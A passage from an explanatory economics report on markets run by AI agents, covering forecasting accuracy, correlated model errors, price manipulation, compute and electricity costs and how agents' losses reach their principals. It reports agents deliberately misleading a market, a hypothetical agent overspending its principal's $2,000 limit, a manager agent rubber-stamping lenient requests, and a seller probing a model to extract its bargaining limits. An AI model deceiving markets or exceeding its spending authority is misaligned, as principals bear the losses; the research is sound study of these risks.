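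Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the July comparison used human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) treats the tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than strict contests, although its author works with one of the companies that did well.

Agents' forecasts may add little for someone who can already see a market price. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 entrants scored worse on these questions than the price they were given, and that no entrant beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of entrants tested. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment suspects that some entrants copy live prices. If agents do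 that, people who consult them get the same price their market already shows.

A forecast can be less accurate than a price and still be useful if it makes different mistakes. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was slightly less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets, but an average that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either alone. If a price implied a 30% chance and the AI forecast was 60%, that average would be about 40%.

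### Do markets of AI traders reach the right price?

Experimenters can build a market in which they know the right price and see whether agents find it. Galanis ran 4,076 markets, each with three AI traders and one of four puzzles like the one above. In the two easier puzzles, the median price of the correct answer was almost £1. In a harder one it was 73p. In the hardest, agents had to reason about what the others could infer from one another's trades, and the median price was 50p, from which an outsider could learn nothing. Over 19% of the markets in that puzzle ended with prices implying that the wrong answer was almost certain.

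Those results are from January 2026. In April, Galanis repeated the test with three of the strongest models then available, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did better on the three easier puzzles. On the hardest, they were right about as often as before, but their wrong prices tended to be near 50p instead of near £0. This still helps outsiders, because a price of 50p won't persuade anyone to make a bad decision. Human traders aren't perfect either. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected less than half of what traders privately knew.

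Share prices are a harder case because they depend partly on what traders expect others to pay later. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) had six agents predict the price of a share over 50 rounds. The share paid an average of 3 guilders a round and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value, the price its income justifies, was 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 guilders. But higher predictions from the agents led to a higher price.

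The researchers first filled each market with copies of a single model. Of the 15 models, three kept the price at or very near 60. Five produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their agents made biased predictions. When human volunteers played the same game in an earlier study, bubbles formed in five of six markets.

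The researchers then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. About half the runs had a bubble, although only two of the six models formed bubbles on their own. In other tests, two models that had priced the share correctly when trading with copies of themselves began to follow the trend when the other agents did. An outsider therefore can't judge a price only from which models set it, because the same six models produced a calm market in one run and a crash in another.

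In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found similar variety in markets where 20 agents traded a share worth 14. DeepSeek V3 agents priced it almost exactly right, while Llama 3.1 70B agents were typically off by about 11. Agents using the newer Llama 3.3 70B were nearly exact. According to Galanis, an older experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), also found prices near the fundamental value. Better reasoning doesn't always help, though, since one model in Saxena and colleagues' experiment formed bubbles only when its reasoning mode was on.

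Agents' instructions can also change the size of bubbles. Ouyang and Sui made bubbles smaller with prompts that discouraged particular biases, and larger with prompts that encouraged them. Outsiders usually can't see the instructions that principals give their agents.

### When many agents make the same mistake

People have good reason to read agents' prices. Agents can study far more material than a person can, and a public price gives everyone the result for free. Human markets have often forecast well. In five US presidential elections, prediction markets were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

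But agents' forecasting errors, like their shopping mistakes, cancel out only to the extent that they are independent. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a standard formula for this. If *N* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

*N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)*

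As *N* grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ *ρ*, so extra forecasters eventually add almost nothing. The correlations in this table come from different sets of questions, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Forecasters | Correlation of errors | Ten are worth | Any number are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 | 3.3 to 10 |
| Different small models | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
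| Copies of one small model | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The figures for small models come from an experiment by Begin and colleagues, in which a market of ten copies answered 68% of questions correctly, compared with 70% for one agent working alone. A market of 40 copies did no better. A common stage of training, in which a model learns which of two answers people or other models prefer, seems to be part of the cause. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have made errors look more alike than usual.

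The other two rows come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested three older commercial models on 568 real forecasting questions and cites the range for people from earlier research. Three companies built those models, yet their errors were more alike than those of the copies in Begin and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose the software firm, which sees a 30% chance that compute prices will rise, finds three agent markets that all point to a rise, and each has been right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the firm should raise its estimate to 96%. If the markets run on the same model and always agree, it should raise its estimate only to 63%, the same as for one market.

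*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may agree because some questions are easy and others hard, even if nothing about the models themselves makes them err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly avoids this problem by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. According to Begin and colleagues, it found widespread correlation among more than 350 models, with more among the more capable ones. The cause doesn't matter much to an outsider deciding how far to trust a price. It matters more for the remedy, because switching models won't help with a question that is hard for all of them.

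Using different models helps on some forecasting questions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions. Removing Grok 4 from that combination reduced accuracy the most because its forecasts were less like the others, even though it was only the third most accurate model on its own. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. The researchers work for Mantic, and the sample is small, so the ranking of the models' contributions is more reliable than their exact sizes.

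Shared errors are also common in forecasts that don't come from AI agents. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that combining 28 COVID-19 models would have given a 97% improvement if their errors had been independent and unbiased. The actual improvement was 34%.

It's unclear how much people's forecasts have come to follow AI's. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared. People's forecasts moved towards what AI models would have predicted, but their general movement towards the truth could explain the whole shift. However, the test would probably have missed a small effect. Metaculus forecasters are also much better than average, and people who know less about a subject may be more inclined to follow an agent's price.

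### Faking a price that people watch

Someone who profits from outsiders' reactions may be willing to lose money in the agent market. For example, a data centre operator that wants customers to sign long contracts could bet in the agent market that compute will get more expensive, to make a price rise look likely.

This is cheap in a thin market. Many prediction markets use a program that always accepts trades and raises the price as people buy. Under one common formula, pushing the price of a $1 contract from *p* to *q* costs *b* × ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)), where *b* sets how thick the market is. With *b* at $100, going from 50 to 90 cents costs $161 and gets the data centre 220 contracts. If the true chance is 50%, they are worth $110 on average, so it expects to lose $51. If one worried customer then ordered 10,000 GPU-hours at 10 cents above the usual price, the data centre would make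 $1,000. In a market 100 times as thick, the expected loss would be about $5,100, and the data centre would have to mislead more customers to make a profit.

Another trader who knows the true chance is 50% can bet against the data centre until the price returns to 50 cents, and can expect to win the $51 the data centre loses. Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that manipulators can even make prices more accurate, because they give informed traders someone to trade against. Begin and colleagues found some support for this among AI agents. When eight of ten agents were trying to mislead the market, it got 55% of questions right. Its accuracy rose to 77% when the dishonest agents refused to bet against a strong consensus. But the data centre has no reason to refuse such bets, since its profit comes from outside the market.

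Corrections may also take a long time. Galanis cites an experiment in which researchers randomly disturbed prices in 817 human prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. In his own agent markets, starting the price at 30p, 50p or 70p made no detectable difference on average, but it did in the hardest puzzle, where agents were worst at finding the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that thin markets on distant events are especially exposed to manipulation, since rich participants may want to influence what people believe about the future of AI.

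Past sales are even easier to fake, by wash trading. On x402, a seller could record a hundred sales of code reviews to herself at $50 each and lose nothing except any fees. Standing offers are a better guide for outsiders because anyone can accept them, so a seller who advertises a price she doesn't mean may have to honour it.

### What an agent's bids reveal

Outsiders can also learn about a principal from what her agent does. The first agent in Galanis's puzzle couldn't use its sales figure without revealing it, because others could infer the figure from the 75p price.

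Suppose a firm tells its agent to buy 10,000 GPU-hours before a product launch, paying at most $2.60 each. Once the agent has bought a few thousand, sellers will notice a large buyer and raise their prices. A rival may guess that a launch is coming. Large traders in ordinary markets split up their orders and hide them among other people's, but a thin agent market has few other orders to hide among. On x402, a rival who learned which wallet belonged to the firm could watch its payments on the public ledger.

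The agent could also reveal its limit, known as a reserve price. If it always opens at 80% of the limit, a seller who knows this can divide an opening offer of $2.08 by 0.8 and ask for $2.60. People have bargaining habits too, but those habits differ from person to person. If thousands of agents run on the same model, a seller could rent that model, practise against it with limits she has set herself, and learn its habits. None of the experiments above tested this attack.

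Galanis's results suggest that agents try to keep secrets but don't plan this very well. When agents could post public comments, their comments in 99% of markets were shorter on average than their private reasoning and left information out. But agents became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as though each of those rounds were the last, even in games that they knew would last nine rounds. They also didn't become more open on their own final turn, when they had nothing to lose by being honest.

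If this kind of leakage is common, prices may contain less information. A principal who pays for research will earn less from it if other traders can copy her agent's first few orders, so she may stop paying for it. Galanis cites a 2018 stock market study in which algorithmic trading reduced the effort investors put into finding new information, although other studies he cites found that it improved price discovery.

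## Does agents' demand for compute and electricity raise prices for everyone else?

Each message an AI agent sends while haggling requires running a model, which uses chips and the electricity to power and cool them. Other people want the same chips and electricity, so trade between agents can raise the prices they pay even if no money, goods or information leaves the agent market.

Data centres are already raising some electricity costs, most clearly in the eastern United States. But the available figures cover every kind of AI, and often ordinary web services too. Trade between agents probably accounts for a tiny part of the total so far.

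### How far extra demand moves a price

The effect depends on how strongly sellers and buyers respond to a higher price. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut back. For small changes:

*price rise ≈ increase in demand at the old price ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)*

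Suppose agents use 5% of the compute on a market and then double their use, so that buyers want 5% more at the old price. If the elasticities are 0.2 for supply and 0.3 for demand, the price rises by 5% ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 10%. At that price, sellers provide 2% more and buyers give up 3% of what they wanted, which together cover the extra 5%. Most of the compute for the agents' extra work therefore comes from other work that buyers drop. For example, a university laboratory might run fewer experiments.

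If sellers can expand easily, the same extra demand has much less effect:

| Situation | Elasticity of supply | Elasticity of demand | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers have little spare capacity | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10% |
| The same, but buyers barely cut back | 0.2 | 0.1 | 17% |
| Sellers can expand easily | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2% |

The second row may be closer to electricity in the short run. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites a typical estimate of about 0.1 for how much customers cut back when prices rise.

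The formula understates the effect of large changes. If the agents' use grew tenfold instead of doubling, the formula would give a 90% price rise for the first row, but an exact calculation with the same elasticities gives 110%.

### Chips and memory

A GPU-hour costs $2.00 outside the example market. If agents everywhere doubled their use under the conditions in the table's first row, the price would rise to $2.20 for agents and all other customers. Traders who resell GPU-hours between markets would help spread the increase. Nobody seems to have estimated how much agents' demand adds to actual GPU rental prices.

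The rental price of a particular chip is also a poor guide to scarcity. A chip loses value as faster ones appear, so its price can fall while compute gets scarcer. The price of a fixed amount of computing work would be a better measure, but software improvements lower that too.

The evidence of scarcity is clearer for memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency, describes a shortage that developed within six months and will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers make this memory from the same kind of silicon wafers as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. If they switch production to memory for AI chips, people who have never used an agent may pay more for a phone.

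A shortage suggests that supply is currently inelastic, so extra demand from agents would raise prices more than it would in a market where factories could expand within weeks. We can't tell from a shortage alone how far prices have risen.

### Wholesale electricity

The most detailed estimates come from PJM Interconnection, a grid operator that serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, according to Power Magazine. PJM's customers pay for the energy they use and for capacity, which is the availability of power plants when demand peaks. PJM buys capacity in auctions, normally three years in advance, based on its forecast of demand.

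PJM capacity for 2024/25 cost $28.92 per megawatt per day. The price rose to $269.92 for the following year and has been above $320 in each of the three auctions since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that data centres account for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction. Over four auctions, their share is $29.4 billion, or 46% of all charges. Customers won't pay the full $16.4 billion, because some power companies supply themselves or have private contracts that the auction price doesn't affect.

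Some of these charges have already reached buyers of wholesale power. In the first half of 2026, they paid $114.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for energy, capacity, transmission and smaller services. Monitoring Analytics calculates that they would have paid $103.40 if data centres had not raised the price of capacity. The difference of about $11 is less than a third of the total increase from $76.16 in the first half of 2025. Higher energy prices account for more of the increase. In January, energy alone cost $155 per MWh, more than three times as much as in any month from March to June.

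However, the $11 doesn't include any effect that data centres had on energy prices or transmission costs, so the full effect is probably larger, but by an unknown amount. Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication, notes the same omission in a similar estimate for January to July.

Most of the effect on capacity prices comes from data centres that companies have yet to build. Utility Dive reports that Monitoring Analytics attributed $6.5 billion of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centres, including about $6.2 billion for ones that didn't exist yet but might open by the 2027/28 delivery year. If companies cancel some of them, customers will still have paid for the capacity.

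In November 2026, consumer advocates and Monitoring Analytics asked PJM to postpone its next capacity auction until it removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). The auction could otherwise add another $5 billion to $10 billion to bills, according to *Electricity grid watchdog warns of higher prices after delayed PJM market reforms* (Hall, 2026). PJM's board refused. It argued that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that a price cap already protected customers, according to Phillips's opinion newsletter, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*.

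The July auction had already reached that cap, and PJM still bought about 6.8 gigawatts (GW) less than it needed. The elasticity formula doesn't work under those conditions because extra demand can't raise the capacity price any further. The extra demand adds to the shortfall, so customers face a greater risk of blackouts instead of a higher charge.

### Household bills

Higher wholesale prices don't always mean higher household rates. In most markets, the price follows the cost of supplying one more unit, but household electricity rates also have to cover the fixed costs of the whole system. A large new customer can share those costs and lower everyone else's rate.

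Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. Its lines and power plants cost $1 billion a year, or 10 cents per kWh, and fuel and other running costs add 4 cents, so customers pay 14 cents. A data centre then raises sales to 11 billion kWh, and running costs rise to 4.5 cents because the utility has to use less efficient plants. If the existing lines and plants can handle the load, their cost falls to 9.1 cents per kWh and customers pay 13.6 cents. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new ones, customers pay 15.4 cents.

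Watten and colleagues estimate that data centres lowered household electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. By their estimate, a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity reduced rates by about 0.4%, which adds up to about 6% for the average customer from 2019 to 2024. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry.

A simple comparison between states could mislead, because companies might build data centres where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of highway planned for each state in a 1947 plan for the interstate system. They argue that, after allowing for population and GDP, the plan affects electricity prices only through where companies build data centres. The link between the highways and data centres is fairly weak by the usual statistical standards, although they used a significance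 test designed for such cases. Highways may also attract warehouses and factories, which spread fixed costs just as data centres do. If so, the savings attributed to data centres came partly from these other customers.

The result also covers a period before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse the effect. The IEA expects demand growth to lower prices where there is spare capacity and raise them where supply is tight, so the older national result and the recent PJM figures can both be right.

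Other evidence points to higher bills in some places. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates in some US counties after their first data centre arrived. According to *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, from the newsletter theenergynewsbeat, New Jersey's utility board said in June 2025 that capacity prices were "the main driver" of increases of $22.67 to $28.02 in monthly bills. But data centres caused only part of the rise in capacity prices. If a supplier passed on the full $11 per MWh that Monitoring Analytics attributes to them, a household using 900 kWh a month would pay about $10 more a month.

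Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what could happen in Texas if companies built all 371 data centres announced there, which would demand a total of 38.9 GW by 2030. They worked out the cheapest way to expand power plants, storage and transmission lines, allowing new gas plants only at existing gas sites. They then estimated the effects on wholesale prices and transmission charges from May to October.

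With 2023 weather, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $15 a month for the same 900 kWh. Wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and new transmission for the rest. With weather from other years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. It fell to 0.92 cents if companies could build gas plants next to the data centres.

These results come from a model, and some of the announced data centres may never open. Location also matters. If Texas added 5 GW of demand without building anything else, the grid would fail to deliver about 35 gigawatt-hours over the season if the demand was in Houston, but more than 500 times as much if it was in Childress, in the north of the state. An agent market's effect on other people could therefore depend on which data centre runs its agents, and the principals probably don't know which one does.

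### How much comes from trade between agents?

None of these estimates isolates agents, let alone trade between them. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of world demand, according to the IEA. That includes electricity for training models, answering people's questions, and running websites unrelated to AI. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) uses such totals to look for signs of an emerging agent economy, but acknowledges that it doesn't directly measure what people delegate to agents. Nobody has consistent worldwide data on that delegation.

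Even with better records, it would be hard to decide which compute to attribute to trade between agents. Suppose one agent pays another to write a program. The compute they use to find each other and agree on a price is needed only because they trade. But the compute used to write the program might have been needed anyway, since the first agent could have written it itself.

Trade can even save compute. Suppose ten agents need the same market report, and producing it takes 2 million tokens (here, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). If each agent produces its own, they use 20 million tokens. If one agent produces it and each of the others spends 100,000 tokens on buying a copy, they use 2.9 million. The saving shrinks if many agents start buying reports they would otherwise have done without, because getting one now takes fewer tokens.

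A rough upper bound for the trading itself is easier to calculate:

*electricity used = number of trades × tokens per trade × electricity per token*

This estimate treats all 176 million x402 transactions in Harvey's count as trades between agents, although most of them probably were not. If each trade takes 100,000 tokens across both agents, and each token takes 0.001 watt-hours, then each trade would use 0.1 kWh. All of them together would use 0.0176 TWh, less than 0.004% of the electricity data centres used in 2025. The figures for tokens per trade and energy per token are invented, and meant to be high for such small purchases.

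The value of agents' trades should also limit their electricity use, since a sensible principal won't keep paying more for electricity than her agent's trades are worth. If agents had spent a sum equal to Keyrock's entire $73 million on electricity at 10 cents per kWh, they would have used 0.73 TWh, or 0.15% of the data-centre total. If agents' trade accounted for the same share of the $11 per MWh in PJM, it would cost a household using 900 kWh a month less than 2 cents a month.

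These calculations leave out trade inside companies' own systems, agents' dealings on crypto exchanges, and most of the compute that agents use to make what they sell. They also cover only electricity that agents have already used. PJM's capacity prices depend largely on data centres that companies plan to build, and companies may be planning some of these because they expect agents to need far more compute. Agents could therefore have raised bills by more than their current use suggests, but estimating how much more would require knowing why each company decided to build.

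Even with perfect data on agents' use, their share of a price increase would depend on how someone counted it. In the Texas model, wholesale prices add 1.12 cents per kWh to household costs when all the announced data centres are running, 0.76 cents when three quarters of the demand is there, and 0.67 cents when only a quarter is. Suppose agents were responsible for a quarter of the demand:

| How to count the agents' part | Cents per kWh |
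|---|---|
| A quarter of the total increase | 0.28 |
| What households would save if the agents left | 0.36 |
| What agents would add if there were no other data centres | 0.67 |

All three answers are correct, but they answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to limit agent trade needs the second answer, because the other data centres would still be there. The same issue affects Monitoring Analytics' figures. When supply is tight, removing any large group of customers from the forecast would lower the capacity price a lot, so the costs attributed to several groups in this way could add up to more than the total cost.

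### Supply and efficiency

High prices encourage companies to build more, so a price increase may be temporary. The IEA reports that large technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to grow by another 75% in 2026. Much of this pays for new data centres, which add to the supply of compute. Orders for gas turbines, which generate electricity, rose by 70% in 2025. If supply becomes ten times as elastic over several years, as in the first and last rows of the elasticity table, a 10% price rise shrinks to about 2%.

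PJM's experience suggests that this can take a long time. Despite the high price, only about 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity cleared in the July 2026 auction, compared with a shortfall of about 6,800 megawatts. The State of New Jersey blames obstacles outside the market for slowing construction, and says investors are reluctant to build because they don't know how much demand data centres will create or how PJM will change its rules. New data centres also increase demand for electricity, so relieving a chip shortage can make a power shortage worse.

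Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025 because people used AI more and gave it more demanding work. It rose despite efficiency gains, which should reduce what each agent needs. The IEA estimates that the energy required for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least 90% a year. If the energy required fell by 90% for every task, those data centres could do 15 times as many tasks of the same kind with 50% more electricity.

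Agents could repeat this pattern. The IEA calculates that if a simple AI query replaced every conventional internet search, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. But it says agents' tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. If agents made as many trades as people make searches, and each trade used 100 times as much energy as a simple query, the trades could use up to 400 TWh a year, over four fifths of what all data centres used in 2025. Another 90% efficiency gain would cut this to 40 TWh, unless agents responded by trading ten times as often.

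## How do agents' gains and losses reach the people and firms behind them?

When an agent loses money, its principal may spend less or sell other assets to repay a loan. Either response affects people outside the agent economy, even if no money or goods leave it.

Suppose the operator of the example market admits that it has only 40 cents for each dollar it owes, and stops all withdrawals. A principal with $50,000 of credits now expects to get back about $20,000, so she is $30,000 poorer on paper, although no dollars have moved. Nobody seems to have measured how principals respond to such losses. The best evidence on how they affect spending comes from households that own crypto-assets, and the argument that they lead to forced sales is mostly theoretical.

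### How much less would she spend?

The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar that someone spends. For a change in wealth, it is usually only a few cents per dollar a year. At 5 cents per dollar, a $30,000 loss cuts the principal's yearly spending by $1,500. If all 200 principals in the example market lost that much and cut their spending by the same amount, the businesses they buy from would lose $300,000 of sales a year.

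Aiello, Baker and colleagues (2024) estimated this share for crypto gains in *The Effects of Cryptocurrency Wealth on Household Consumption and Investment*, using bank and card records from about 166,000 US households between 2014 and 2023. The records show transfers to and from crypto exchanges but not what people bought there, so the researchers calculated the value of each household's holdings by assuming a mix of bitcoin and ether.

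Comparing gains with spending could mislead. Someone who wants a new car might put extra money into crypto, hoping to earn enough to buy it. If the bet pays off, the data show both a gain and a car purchase, although she wanted the car before she invested. Aiello and colleagues therefore isolated the part of each gain that came from price changes on coins the household had held a year earlier. This lowered their estimate of spending per dollar of gain from 11 cents to 9 cents. The last column below applies their estimates to the principal's loss.

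| Who is spending, and from what | Cents per dollar | Yearly cut after a $30,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Households without crypto, from share gains | 5 | $1,500 |
| Crypto owners, from share gains | 7 | $2,100 |
| Crypto owners, from crypto gains | 9 | $2,700 |
| Crypto owners who save little | 14 | $4,200 |
| Crypto owners who save a lot | 5 | $1,500 |

Crypto owners also spend more of their gains on shares than other people do, so part of the difference comes from the owners themselves. People and firms that let software trade for them may be unusual too. Spending fell by 11 cents for each dollar lost and rose by 8 cents for each dollar gained, but the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant.

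These estimates leave out 2020 and 2021, when richer households had large investment gains but couldn't go out and spend them. With those years included, the estimates turn negative.

Weber, Candia and colleagues (2026) found a narrower effect in *Do You Even Crypto, Bro?*, a newer survey of thousands of US households' investments and purchases. If the price of bitcoin doubled, a household with all its financial wealth in crypto became 1.4 percentage points more likely to buy a durable good, such as a computer or a car. About 20% of households buy one in a given quarter. Everyday spending barely changed, and the effect on durables was gone by the next quarter. Weber and colleagues conclude that people treat crypto gains like small lottery winnings.

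Aiello and colleagues, by contrast, found that some of the extra money went on groceries and restaurants. The two studies cover different years. For this part, Weber and colleagues used surveys from 2018 to 2021, including the pandemic years that Aiello and colleagues dropped. Bank records are also probably more reliable than people's memory of their spending. But if Weber and colleagues are right, the principal would put off buying a fridge and otherwise live as before, and the $1,500 would be too high.

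That estimate could also be too low. If a freelancer's agent sells work for her every week, she may think of the proceeds as pay rather than investment gains. People spend about three times as large a share of a one-time payment, such as a government stimulus cheque, as Aiello and colleagues found they spend of crypto gains. Firms are harder to predict, because one whose agent loses $30,000 might cancel a hire or not react at all.

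Most of the gains in the bank records were unrealised, so people spent more without selling their coins, though they could have sold at any time. A principal who can never exchange her credits for dollars has less reason to feel richer when her balance grows. Her credits still have some value if they buy work she would otherwise pay for in dollars.

Gains that people cash out can affect their neighbours. Aiello and colleagues found that renters became homeowners at higher rates after large withdrawals from crypto exchanges. After bitcoin's rise in late 2017, house prices grew about 0.43 percentage points faster in counties with a lot of crypto wealth than in counties with little. Home buyers in the crypto-rich counties would have paid more even if they had never owned crypto.

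Agents' balances are much too small today for their losses to have much effect on total spending. On a generous estimate based on Keyrock's total, agents on x402 might hold $3 million. If their principals lost all of it and cut their annual spending by 9 cents for each dollar lost, spending worldwide would fall by $270,000 a year.

### When a loss forces a sale

Borrowing makes the response much larger. Suppose the principal owns $50,000 of credits and $100,000 of shares, and owes $100,000. Her equity, what she owns minus what she owes, is $50,000. Her lender lets her hold assets worth up to three times her equity, so with $150,000 of assets she is at the limit.

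| | Before the loss | After the loss | After selling shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $150,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Debt | $100,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Equity | $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Assets ÷ equity | 3 | 6 | 3 |

To get back to the limit, she has to sell $60,000 of assets and repay debt with the money. She can't sell her credits because the operator has stopped withdrawals, so she sells shares, which have nothing to do with AI agents. In general:

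*forced sales = (allowed ratio of assets to equity − 1) × loss*

At a ratio of 3, she sells twice what she lost. At a ratio of 2, she would sell $30,000, and with no debt she wouldn't have to sell anything. She could also avoid the sale by repaying some of the loan from savings or persuading the lender to wait.

If all 200 principals were in her position, they would sell $12 million of shares, which a large stock exchange would absorb easily. But sales of that size could lower the price of a thinly traded asset. If her remaining $40,000 of shares fell by 5%, she would lose another $2,000 and have to sell $4,000 more.

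The lender can lose as well. If the principal had put all $150,000 into credits, she would have $60,000 left and owe $100,000. Unless she had other money, the lender would lose $40,000 and might become less willing to lend to people who have never used an agent. Such losses would be more dangerous if they hit many lenders at once.

A loss can also spread between markets without a lender demanding anything. Kyle and Xiong (2001), in *Contagion as a Wealth Effect*, model two markets and three groups of traders. Noise traders buy and sell at random in one of the markets. Long-term investors buy when a price is low compared with the asset's underlying value and sell when it is high. Convergence traders bet in both markets that prices will return to normal.

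The convergence traders have logarithmic utility, which means roughly that they take risks in proportion to their wealth. If one of them has $100,000 and loses $25,000 in an agent market, she will want to hold about a quarter less of the asset in the other market too, although nothing about that asset has changed. When many convergence traders do this, their sales push down prices in both markets. Returns become more volatile and more similar, so investors get less protection from spreading their money across the two.

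The two assets in Kyle and Xiong's model need only have owners in common, unlike the futures and shares in the flash crash. A principal whose agents trade GPU-hours in one market and election bets in another could therefore link the two markets.

This is a theoretical result, and agents might not behave like the traders in the model. For example, an agent with orders to stop trading after a 10% loss would sell sooner and more abruptly than those traders. However, Gromb and Vayanos (2015) show in *The Dynamics of Financially Constrained Arbitrage* that arbitrageurs' activity tends to recover after they lose capital. Price gaps widen when they withdraw, so their remaining trades earn more and they can gradually rebuild their capital, provided they have some left.

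### What agents have earned and lost with real money

The sums in public experiments have been small so far, and AI agents have often lost money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each could search the web, make notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes, and nobody overruled its decisions.

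All six agents lost money. Their losses ranged from 16.0% to 30.8%, and their combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $45,600. Whoever funded the accounts bore these losses. The money went to the traders on the other side of the bets and to Kalshi in fees, so most of it was a transfer within the human economy.

These results fit Dominus's finding that AI forecasters didn't beat the market prices they were given. To profit, an agent has to be more accurate than the price by enough to cover its trading costs. An agent that buys at 50 cents when it could resell at only 48 is immediately down 4%. But frequent trading doesn't explain which models did worst. The model that lost the most made only 129 trades, the fewest of the six, while Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 and came fourth. Doing more research didn't improve results.

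Zhang and colleagues found that the same models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket in four weeks, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi over the same period. The agents could choose any available bet on Polymarket, but only from a fixed list of 29 types on Kalshi. One of the six models made no trades on Polymarket, and its return of zero makes the average loss there smaller. Some of the others traded little, so caution may explain as much of the difference as skill. Newer models might also do better, but the researchers tested four of them only with simulated money, for three days.

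Each agent had a separate account, couldn't borrow or move money between accounts, and couldn't put more than 15% of its account into one market. Under these rules, the person or firm behind an agent can lose the money they put in its account, but the agent's trading can't force them to sell other assets.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The first version lost money. According to Anthropic, it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and staff talked it into giving discounts and free goods. Its biggest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

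Weeks with losses largely disappeared after the shopkeeper agent was given newer models, better software and a rule that it must check costs before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as the shop's manager, helped less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper still needed a person's approval to buy stock, so the trial did not test what happens when an agent controls all the spending.

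In Anthropic's office market, trades only moved money from the starting budgets between participants. As a group, they could gain only by swapping things they didn't want for things they did. Some seem to have found this worthwhile, since 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

### Who pays when an agent overspends?

Suppose a principal tells her agent to spend no more than $2,000 on compute, and it orders $10,000 worth. The agent owns nothing, so somebody else has to bear the extra $8,000, perhaps the principal, the data centre, or the company that built the agent. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Ordinary contract and consumer law still applies to the people and firms involved, but it may be unclear who bears the loss when an agent ignores its principal's sound instructions.

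In practice, the loss usually falls first on whoever has already paid or delivered. If the money came from the agent's wallet, the principal has lost it and must persuade someone to give it back. If the agent ordered on credit, the data centre has supplied the compute and must collect payment. Who bears the loss affects who cuts back. A household that has to pay the $8,000 may cancel a holiday, whereas a software company that refunds it might recover the money through higher fees for thousands of customers.

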